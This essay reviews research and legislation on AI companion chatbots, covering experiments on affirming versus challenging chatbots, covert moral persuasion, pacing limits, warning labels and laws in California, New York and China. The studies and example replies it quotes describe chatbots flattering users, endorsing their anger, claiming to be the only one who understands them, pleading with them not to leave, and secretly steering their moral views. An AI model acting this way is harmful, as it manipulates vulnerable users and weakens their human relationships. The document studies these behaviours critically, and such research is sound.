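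In *The Quest for Connection in AI Companions*, Baggot (2025) criticises these products from a Catholic perspective, but he accepts that they can be a safe place to practise social skills for people such as trauma survivors, neurodivergent people and those struggling to settle in somewhere new. He also points out that friends and mentors can correct a chatbot's bad advice. The people with the strongest case for using a companion may therefore have nobody to notice when it misleads them.

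Human friends also flatter, as Meng pointed out in a letter to *Science*, and people seem to want them to. In the first of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people to describe a personal situation and rate how much different kinds of support would matter, either from someone close to them or from an AI. People wanted understanding and care much more from someone close (d = 0.77), and also validation and recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They wanted practical advice and new perspectives about equally from both.

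Even a loyal friend has values that the user didn't choose. The friend may hate screaming because of their own father, and this will come out sooner or later, however kind they are. Most people also have more than one friend, and friends tend to be indulgent about different things. *Can't help falling in love… with a bot?*, an analysis of YouTube comments on AI intimacy, quotes someone who values a husband because he "will disagree with me about things". Commenters both for and against AI companions complained that the companions agree too readily. But people who comment on such videos probably have stronger views than most, so their comments don't show what users in general want.

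Friends and relatives can't always correct a chatbot's influence, either, and their disagreement is of limited use once the user has stopped trusting them. Baggot describes people who become convinced, with a chatbot's encouragement, that they have made a brilliant discovery. When relatives point out the flaws, some realize they were wrong, but others decide that the relatives are ignorant or envious.

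### Three weeks with an affirming chatbot

The three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues is also the most direct test of whether affirming chatbots displace friends and family. It compared affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots with no chatbot among 1,364 American adults, and those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it. All three chatbots ran on GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, so the experiment varied affirmation, not mirroring. But the neutral chatbot's replies left out validating as well as approving language, which may have made them less comforting.

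The table compares people who had the affirming chatbot with people who had the neutral one.

| Outcome | Result with the affirming chatbot | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close people over the chatbot as a source of advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 5.51, compared with 5.70 | 0.20 |
| How much more understood people felt by other people than by the chatbot | 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 | 0.25 |
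| Time spent with other people | No significant difference | −0.03 |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference | −0.08 |
| Intellectual humility | No significant difference | 0.01 |

After three weeks, people with the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. That is striking after so short a time, especially since the chatbot remembered nothing between conversations. But affirmation itself contributed only modestly, since people with the neutral chatbot were not much less inclined to take a problem to theirs.

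The drop in social satisfaction was also small, and people with the affirming chatbot were still fairly satisfied on average. Ibrahim and colleagues think the chatbot raised the standard by which people judged their friends. In their analysis, the narrower gap between how understood participants felt by people and by the chatbot accounted for 41% of the drop. But they didn't randomly assign how understood participants felt, so something else could have affected both the gap and satisfaction. Resentment towards the people discussed is a less likely explanation, because affirmation did not make participants blame the other person more in the team's single-conversation study. The researchers planned to measure satisfaction but treated it as exploratory, which is another reason to replicate the result.

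Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study did not see less of other people. This is evidence against displacement, but the researchers set the number of conversations at 12 over three weeks, which left a lot of time for friends. The study also compared two chatbots, so it can measure only what affirmation adds, not the effect of starting to confide in a chatbot. The French trial, which compared regular chatbot conversations with ordinary life, did find that people spent less time with friends and family.

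Time with other people is also an imperfect measure of exposure to their values. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming or a neutral chatbot, then thought about discussing it with a particular friend, partner or relative. Those who had talked to the affirming chatbot felt more strongly that they had already talked about it enough (d = 0.26) and expected that making the other person understand would take more effort (d = 0.18). The furious user might therefore still have dinner with a friend but never mention the quarrel, so the friend would have no chance to object. However, the study did not check whether people went on to have the conversation.

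Three weeks of affirmation slightly changed whom people wanted to ask for advice, but there was no sign that it reduced their contact with others. The researchers didn't measure how often anyone disagreed with the participants, so the claim that chatbots replace people who would object remains unproven. The effects were no stronger among people with weaker social networks, which is somewhat reassuring about isolated users.

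Companion chatbots may displace human relationships for people who have long relationships with them. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, suggests two ways this could happen. Compromise and mutual care may come to seem less worthwhile when a companion is always available and asks for nothing. Users may also give the companion time and affection that they would otherwise give to other people. Some participants liked being able to concentrate almost entirely on their own needs, and others spent more and more time with the companion and less with friends. Their accounts make displacement plausible in committed users but can't establish how common it is.

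### Which chatbot people choose

People may not use a less agreeable chatbot even when they are offered one. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people talk briefly to an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and then pick the one they would most like to continue with. They picked the affirming chatbot 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Each conversation had only three turns, so the study does not show whether the preference would last with longer use.

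There seems to be a limit to how much agreement people want. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, compared an ordinary chatbot with one instructed to be more sycophantic, and people found the more sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. This result is compatible with Ibrahim and colleagues' if ordinary chatbots already agree with people about as much as people like. Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral chatbot would then have agreed less than people like, and Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic one would have agreed more.

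### Whether agreement makes opinions more extreme

People's opinions might become more extreme if chatbots shield them from competing values. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested this in three experiments with a total of 3,285 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, another with a chatbot instructed to question them, and a third with a chatbot that had no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

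*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and raised people's certainty by 4.04 points. A questioning chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. These changes are small, but each followed only a brief conversation. A chatbot without special instructions did not make attitudes significantly more extreme, so the danger may come mainly from chatbots that a company or user has set up to agree.

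People considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the questioning one highly biased. Those who had to talk to the questioning chatbot still moderated their views, but outside an experiment people can stop using a chatbot they regard as biased, which could make a dissenting one less useful. Validation also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect of this sort after three weeks (d = 0.06 compared with the neutral chatbot), so the increase may fade, or may appear only in comparison with other kinds of conversation.

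The third experiment, with 1,183 people, is the most relevant to mirroring. Some of the validating and questioning chatbots offered facts about the topic, and others only agreed or disagreed. When the chatbots offered facts, people's attitudes ended up more extreme after validation than after questioning. Without facts, there was no such difference. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. A supporter of gun control may therefore become more extreme after reading statistics that all favour her side, but not after reading that her anger about shootings makes sense. None of the chatbots was designed to mirror emotion, but the result suggests that mirroring alone would have little effect on political opinions.

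Tone may still matter a little. In *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), people read search results that favoured or opposed ranked-choice voting, a system in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The slant of the information strongly affected their attitudes, and a flattering tone had a smaller but significant effect. Many people had probably thought little about the system, so their views may have been easier to change than views on abortion.

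### When a chatbot brings in values of its own

Even a sycophantic chatbot does more than repeat a user's opinions. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 people each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how much money to give a stranger or how much to contribute to a common fund. People first indicated which way they were leaning, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or neither before deciding. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for people's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not used a chatbot.

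Conlon and Schwardmann found that the chatbot brought people's decisions closer together, although 82.3% of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected it to push people further apart. A more sycophantic version brought people together less, but it did not drive them significantly further apart than having no chatbot. The convergence was about as strong for moral decisions as for others.

One explanation is that people expect some flattery and allow for it. If someone who wants to keep all the money expects a chatbot to give five reasons for doing so and it gives only three, they might infer that their case is weaker than they thought. Consistent with this, choices converged less among people who used AI less often and presumably knew less about how it tends to respond. But dividing money with a stranger does little to threaten people's view of themselves. The furious user has more reason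 to hold on to a favourable answer, and may discount it less carefully.

Convergence also doesn't guarantee a wide range of values. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the Financial Times' data editor that AI tends to move people towards mainstream consensus and expert judgement. If so, a member of a small religious community who talks to a chatbot every evening might encounter more views that differ from her own, but society could become less varied if everyone's chatbot recommended much the same thing.

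Developers can also choose which values a chatbot promotes. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people in Hong Kong rate how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative despite her poor performance. After rating four of the acts, people discussed each for five minutes with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their minds. It raised excuses, such as pressure on the person involved, if they had rated the act above 5, and points such as foreseeable harm if they had rated it below 5. After rating the other four, they discussed harmless subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

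| | Before the chat | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Chat about something else | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

The effect sizes rose over two weeks, from 0.74 to 1.04 for leniency and from 1.58 to more than 2 for strictness. But the ratings after two weeks did not differ significantly from those taken straight after the chat, so there is better evidence that the effect lasted than that it grew. People's ratings of acts they had judged harshly but never discussed also fell over the two weeks, so some of the later leniency may be ordinary drift towards the middle of the scale rather than a lasting effect of the chat.

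The sample was small and young, with an average age of 23, and only 47 people returned for the follow-up. Because the comparison chats were about other subjects, the experiment can't separate the chatbot's persuasion from the effect of thinking about the act for five minutes. The researchers conclude that participants didn't notice the manipulation, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since a person can like a chatbot while noticing that it has an agenda.

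Unlike a sycophantic chatbot, this one nearly always argued against the person's judgement. It was also instructed to express understanding before offering another perspective, so a chatbot can evidently be sympathetic and still introduce competing values. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* proposes an assistant that would train people's moral reasoning through Socratic discussion, following neutral rules without promoting any values. Users might struggle to tell such an assistant from Teng and colleagues' chatbot, which also asked polite questions and presented itself as neutral.

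People can also adopt a chatbot's moral verdict without hearing any reasons for it. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Participants first read advice for or against pushing, with or without a supporting argument. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to a moral adviser. The table gives the share of people who thought it right to push.

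| Source and form of the advice | After advice to push | After advice not to push |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77% | 23% |
| Moral adviser, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, verdict only | 78% | 19% |

People found advice more plausible when it came with an argument, but they were no more likely to follow it. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people find moral dilemmas uncomfortable and welcome any way out. If they are right, a chatbot that disagrees with its user may change the user's mind without prompting much moral deliberation. An angry user could go from thinking they were right to thinking they should apologise, without being any better able to explain why.

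The experiment covered only one dilemma, whether to push a stranger off a bridge, and people may hold firmer views about their own families. Participants read a transcript instead of having a conversation, and the advice came from the December 2022 version of ChatGPT. By the time the paper appeared, ChatGPT recognised the dilemma and declined to take a side. The experiment also had no group without advice, so its results can't show exactly how much each piece of advice changed people's judgments. In other studies, most people judge it wrong to push the stranger, so the advice to push probably changed more minds than the advice not to.

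## Whether pacing, labels and less affirming replies limit the effects

Companies and lawmakers have mostly tried to limit how long people talk to chatbots and to remind them that they are talking to a machine. Some newer laws also restrict what a chatbot may say. Hardly anyone has tested whether these measures reduce attachment, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether they limit the effects of mirroring. The closest experiments varied how the chatbot was labeled, how much it affirmed users, or how friendly it was.

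### Four kinds of pacing

Pacing features space out, slow or limit a user's contact with a chatbot. The mildest is a break reminder, which suggests a pause after an hour or so. It should interrupt the absorption of a user who is furious with their sister and keeps typing about her without having decided to spend the evening that way. But reminders are easy to dismiss, and people may stop reading one that appears every night. The chatbot can also undermine the reminder, for example by answering "You're leaving already?" when the user says they should probably stop.

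A session cap ends the conversation whether or not the user agrees. It should protect sleep and leave time for other people. But the user can get round it by opening another company's app, and it may cut them off just as they are confessing something painful. Namvarpour and colleagues note that users can experience an outage as a disruption to a relationship, not just a technical fault. A forced break could feel similar and add to the separation distress it was meant to prevent. Rationing may also make the chatbot seem more precious, and someone allowed one hour a day with it might plan the evening around that hour.

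Delayed replies slow the exchange of messages and comfort, and give an angry person time to cool down or ring a friend. But a pause can also make a chatbot seem more human. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), a review, describes an experiment in which a chatbot waited longer when the messages were more complex. People found it more human and more satisfying to talk to. Replika has used a slight delay for this reason. According to *Beyond Words* (2025), delays had this effect even when people knew they were talking to a machine, and other research found that varied response times made people more inclined to follow a chatbot's advice.

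Bhat and Long (2025), in *Emotional Plausibility vs. Emotional Truth*, make a similar complaint about text that appears gradually, as if someone were typing. They argue that it suggests deliberation and that the software could show the whole reply at once. The complaint is only partly fair, since a language model does produce its reply one fragment at a time. All these delays last seconds, whereas few people would mistake a fixed wait of an hour for thought, particularly if the app explained it. An unexplained wait of varying length might be the worst choice, because the user would keep checking for a reply. An early version of California's SB 243 would have made companies take reasonable steps against rewards "at unpredictable intervals", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

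The fourth kind of pacing slows the growth of intimacy. The companion begins politely, asks few personal questions and uses no pet names, then becomes more familiar over several weeks. This should stop a lonely person from feeling on the first evening that they have found a soulmate. But friendships between people also grow gradually, so a slow start could make the bond more convincing. Kirk and colleagues, who ran the month-long British trial, counted gradual self-disclosure among the behaviours that make a model relationship-seeking. A permanent limit on how intimate the chatbot becomes might therefore work better than letting it reach the same intimacy more slowly.

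### The evidence on pacing is indirect

No randomised trial seems to have tested whether any of these measures reduces attachment to a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from social media, phones and games. In 2018 the psychologist Melissa Hunt and her colleagues reported an experiment in which students who limited Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat to ten minutes each a day for three weeks became less lonely than students who carried on as usual. In 2022 the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song found that giving people a tool to set their own daily limits cut their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%.

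Compulsory limits may have less effect. David Zendle and colleagues examined more than seven billion hours of play after China restricted children's gaming in 2019, and found no credible evidence that heavy play had become less common. Their data did not separate children from adults, so they could have missed a drop in heavy play among children.

None of this applies directly to companions. A student who spends less time on Instagram sees fewer pictures of other people's parties, which might be why they feel less lonely, but a person who spends less time with a companion loses a source of comfort. Limits can reduce the time people spend on an app, at least when they choose the limits themselves, but cutting back on a chatbot can make someone miss it more.

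Time limits may also target the wrong habit. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, people who felt dependent on AI chatbots typically used them "several times a day". Frequency of use and changes in use seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. Someone who opens a companion twelve times a day for eight minutes would never see a three-hour reminder and would stay within a two-hour daily limit. The study relied on self-reports, and dependence on AI in general can include dependence on it for work, but the findings are still a reason to track how often people open a companion as well as how long they use it.

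In the British trial, people who had twenty sessions were more willing to say goodbye than people who had one. This difference may not be evidence for pacing, because participants were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and people who signed up for twenty conversations with an AI may have liked such conversations more to begin with.

Even with random assignment, comparing one session with twenty would not have isolated the effect of spacing, because the amount of contact also differs. A test of spacing would compare twenty sessions over one month with twenty over three months. A test of caps would compare limited with unlimited use. Everyone in the longer part of the British trial was limited to five to ten minutes a day, with weekends off, and separation distress still rose. A tight cap evidently doesn't stop attachment from growing. It may slow the growth, but the trial had no unrestricted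 group for comparison.

### A trial that would test it

A better trial could give everyone the same companion for eight weeks and randomly assign them to one of five versions:

- Unlimited use, with no pacing.
- A break reminder after every 30 minutes.
- A cap of 30 minutes a day.
- A fixed two-minute delay before each reply, which the app explains.
- A reserved manner at first, which becomes as friendly as the others by the sixth week.

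The main outcome would be separation distress, rated from 0 to 100. Asking about it while the caps were still running would partly measure annoyance at the caps, so researchers should lift every limit for the last week, then close the service to everyone for two days and ask how much people miss it. To help distinguish dependence from ordinary fondness, they should also record failed attempts to cut down, use of other chatbots, and whom people turned to on bad days.

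The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Setting z₁ to 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size d. For d = 0.1, the formula gives 2 × 2.80² / 0.01 = 1,568, or about 1,600 people in each group and 8,000 in all. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take only about 400 per group. But 0.1 is a sensible target because, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points, it means a difference of three points, half the difference the British trial found between friendly and cold chatbots.

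The required number would be higher. Comparing four kinds of pacing with unlimited use creates four chances of a false positive, and a standard correction for this raises the requirement to about 2,200 people per group. Some people would also drop out. The British trial lost about 10% of its participants, and the trial by OpenAI and MIT lost 61%. If people left the capped group because the cap annoyed them, the rest would no longer be comparable with the other groups, so researchers would need to follow up those who left too. A trial of this size is still feasible, since the French experiment on chatbot conversations had more than 12,000 participants.

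The same trial could test mirroring at little extra cost. Within each group, half the participants would get a chatbot that expresses their emotion back to them, and half would get one that calmly says the emotion makes sense. With about 4,000 people receiving each style of reply, researchers could detect an effect as small as d = 0.06. Testing whether pacing weakens the effect of mirroring would take about four times as many people for an effect of the same size, because it requires comparing one difference with another.

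### What the law requires

California enacted SB 243, its first law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, according to the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025). When a company knows that a user is a minor, its chatbot must by default suggest a break and repeat that it is not human at least every three hours, according to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. A minor can therefore talk to the chatbot for nearly three hours before it has to suggest a break.

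Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much stricter law, SB 1119, on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported the law, which is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The table compares these laws with the rules in New York and China.

| Law | Dates | Pacing | Replies |
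|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Approved 13 October 2025 | Break reminder every three hours for known minors | Reminder to known minors that the chatbot is not human |
| California SB 1119 | Approved 10 September 2026; chatbot limits start 1 July 2027 | Under 18: one hour per session, two hours a day, no push notifications, memory off by default | Under 18: no romantic interest, claims of emotion, excessive flattery or encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support |
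| New York S 9051-B | Signed 28 October 2026; starts 1 January 2027 | Under 18: no use of personal matters learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session | Under 18: no suggestion of human emotions or a personal relationship, no flattery or sycophancy |
| China's interim measures | Issued 10 April 2026; in force since 15 July 2026 | Draft only: break prompt after two hours of continuous use, easy exit | Final rules: no content for minors that could trigger extreme emotional responses |

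Under SB 1119, only a parent can change the time limits (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The daily limit applies across all of one company's chatbots, so a teenager who has used up two hours with one company can go to another. The law also requires reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging breaks or suggesting that a child needs to return often. This requirement covers some of the tactics that companion apps use to keep people talking when they try to say goodbye.

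SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. The section deleting them has no start date of its own, so it probably takes effect on 1 January 2027, like most state laws passed this year. If so, teenagers in California will have neither the old reminder nor the new limits for six months.

New York's law is closer to a rule about how chatbots express emotion. *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (New York State Senate, 2026) covers general assistants as well as companions and allows civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. It doesn't mention mirroring, but some mirrored replies might break it. Suppose the student who failed her chemistry exam is 17, and the chatbot replies "Oh no, I'm gutted for you. And after you gave up Greece for it!" The first sentence suggests the chatbot has human emotions, and the second uses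 something personal she may have told it last week. "It makes sense that you're upset" would probably be legal, since the law allows a direct response to what the user has written about their feelings.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told the Associated Press that several of the categories in New York's law are broad or undefined. She said this raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). A cautious company might make its chatbot cold to every teenager. This could reduce attachment but also drive away teenagers who have nobody else to confide in.

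The limit on personal information is meant to slow intimacy, and California's default against memory has a similar aim. There is little evidence that either works. In the British trial, which involved only adults, four weeks of saved notes mostly made no difference to attachment.

China states its aim most openly. Its draft rules, released in the last days of 2025, targeted addiction and other psychological harms, according to Singer and Sheehan's *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* lists a prompt to take a break after two hours of continuous use and a ban on designs that stop people from leaving. These draft provisions may differ from the rules now in force. The final version restricts content for minors, as Macau Post Daily's *China regulates AI human-like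 interaction services to protect minors* (2026) reports. Companies must also assess safety before launch and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins.

### What companies have done

OpenAI and Character.AI introduced limits before most of these laws. In August 2025, OpenAI began suggesting breaks during long ChatGPT sessions. That October, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November and limit it to two hours a day until then. An age limit ends contact instead of pacing it, so teenagers who were already attached also experienced a separation. The phase-out gave them some time to prepare, whereas Replika users had lost a feature without warning.

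Neither company seems to have published a randomised test of these measures, though both are much better placed than academics to run one. A company with millions of users could show break reminders to a random half of them and find out within weeks whether those people returned less often, though it would also have to ask them how they felt.

A researcher who has studied people who feel addicted to chatbots doubts such measures will be enough. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), she calls companies' recent guardrails a step in the right direction but says many design features and personal circumstances, such as loneliness, contribute to the problem.

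### Labels and reminders

Labels appeal to lawmakers because they are cheap and leave people free to choose. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them in 2026 with 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real conflict of their own with an approving chatbot like the one in Cheng and colleagues' live chats. A random quarter of participants saw no label, and the rest saw one of three banners throughout the conversation. The first read "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

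The table gives the effect of each banner as Cohen's d, compared with no label.

| Outcome | "AI, not human" | Sycophancy warning | Warning with harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | Not significant | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Perceived objectivity | Not significant | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | Not significant | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.05 (not significant) | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
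| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The warnings made people slightly more suspicious of the chatbot, but didn't reliably change how they judged their own conduct. They also didn't make people feel less understood, validated or cared for, which suggests that a label would do little to reduce attachment. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that affirmation works partly through those feelings, which a warning doesn't change. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters users in general but doubt that it is flattering *them*.

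The results don't rule out a small benefit. The researchers had decided in advance that an effect of 0.15 would be large enough to matter. For the strongest warning, the confidence interval for feeling in the right ran from −0.20 to +0.02, which includes a reduction of that size. The interval for willingness to repair the relationship excluded an effect that large.

A bigger problem is that everyone in the trial talked to an affirming chatbot. Without a neutral chatbot for comparison, nobody can tell how much the affirmation influenced participants, or how much of that influence a label could have removed. In the longer experiment described earlier, people with an affirming chatbot were not significantly more certain of their views than people with a neutral one. If affirmation also had little effect on participants' judgement in this trial, a label could not have reduced that effect by much.

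Repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't real might do harm. WUWM (2026) reports that states including New York and California want companies to keep giving users these reminders. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue in an opinion paper that this could worsen distress in people who are already isolated. For example, a widower who has just described missing his wife may already know he is talking to a chatbot, and the notice could just remind him that he is alone.

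No experiment has yet confirmed this argument. The label trial found no sign that a plain AI banner made participants feel less cared for, but a banner at the top of the screen differs from a message that interrupts someone confiding in the chatbot. The trial's participants were also online volunteers with a quarrel to discuss, and probably few of them relied on the chatbot for company. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want companies to word and time reminders carefully, which a fixed three-hour schedule makes difficult. UBC's report, by contrast, suggests that reminders within the chat could help because some users don't know that chatbots aren't real, and both views could be right for different users.

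Letting users ask for an explanation might avoid some of the harm. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, had 22 adults talk to a companion called Day for a month, then showed them its hidden instructions and the goal it had pursued in each conversation. Some felt more in control afterwards, while others were disenchanted. The researchers therefore recommend transparency on demand, although the people who would benefit most from an explanation may be the least inclined to ask for one.

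### Rewriting a reply

Changing what the chatbot says has better experimental support than warning people about it. In the three-week experiment with affirming and neutral chatbots, people who used the neutral one kept a slightly stronger preference for taking problems to friends and family. No comparable trial shows even this small an effect for labels or pacing.

Suppose the furious user writes that they screamed at their sister an hour ago and asks whether the sister was out of line. The table shows how a companion might reply and how a designer could change each part of the reply.

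| Part of the reply | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The anger | "Argh, I'm furious for you!" | "What a rotten evening. Anger can take hours to fade after a row." |
| The screaming | "You were right to scream at her." | "I've only heard your side, so I can't say who was out of line." |
| The sister | "She never thinks about you." | "What do you think upset her most?" |
| The bond with the user | "I'm the only one who really gets you." | Nothing |
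| The ending | "Stay and tell me everything." | "If you want to talk to her tomorrow, we could find a first sentence and stop there tonight." |

The new version still shows some sympathy and treats the anger as understandable, but it no longer endorses the act. Current models can do this in a single reply, as Chi and colleagues found, though keeping it up over a long conversation is harder.

The question about the sister brings in her side, which approving chatbots usually leave out. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest including several perspectives, or asking questions as an interviewer would, before validating the user's view. But such questions could annoy people. Some people who talked to Day felt pushed when it kept asking how things had made them feel. Asking about the sister would also be wrong if the user had screamed because she was hitting them, so a chatbot needs to find out what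 happened before it asks a user to consider the other person's side.

The chatbot's claim to be the only one who understands the user is relationship-seeking behaviour, and the easiest part to remove. The British trial suggests that less of this behaviour means less attachment, but some people also felt worse about its coldest model after a goodbye. The aim should therefore be a chatbot that is friendly without seeking a relationship with the user.

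A chatbot can challenge people's beliefs and still seem empathetic. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of a chatbot that questions people's beliefs about a breakup, such as the belief that they will never find anyone else. By the seventh day, people who had used the chatbot for one session showed a larger drop in distress than people who only filled in questionnaires. A smaller advantage seemed to remain at one month. Participants generally rated the chatbot well for empathy and trust, but some found its directness uncomfortable. Because the control group had no chatbot, the trial can't show that challenging people's beliefs works better than mirroring their sadness.

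The first row of the table matters most for mirroring. A designer could keep "Argh, I'm furious for you!" and change the rest of the reply. Comparing that version with the full rewrite would show whether shared anger does any harm when the chatbot no longer takes sides. If it doesn't, removing it would make companions duller for no benefit.

When people tried affirming, neutral and challenging chatbots side by side, more than half preferred the affirming one. If only one company makes its chatbot less affirming, it may lose users to competitors, which is an argument for rules that apply to all companies.

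### Help with leaving

Someone who is already attached needs a way to leave as well as better replies. The simplest help is an ordinary farewell. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people who heard "Goodbye and take care" left within seconds, while pleas and hints kept people talking longer. A companion could also ask whether the user has someone to see that week, though that question might hurt a person who doesn't.

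Quitting a companion app for good often takes more than one attempt. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend both technical and emotional support, including letting users control what the chatbot remembers and move their data elsewhere. Saved conversations might comfort a person who is grieving, but they also make it easier to rebuild the same companion on another app. The user should probably decide whether to keep them, since a person who lost a companion when a company went bankrupt needs different help from one who has been trying to quit for months.

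In UBC's report, some people who had cut down did so with hobbies such as writing, drawing or gaming. For those with an emotional attachment, building real-world relationships helped most. These are users' own accounts, and people who found friends may have been in a better position to cut down anyway. But they suggest that a chatbot could help while the user still trusts it, for example by working with them on a message to get back in touch with an old friend.

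It is hard to know when to offer this help. *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon team that is looking for "the right moment to intervene". The team is using court documents and simulated conversations to trace how unhealthy attachments develop, and is considering alerts to users and changes to the chatbot's replies. Most people would find a warning in the first week absurd, but by the time they are grieving over an outage, it may feel like another rejection.
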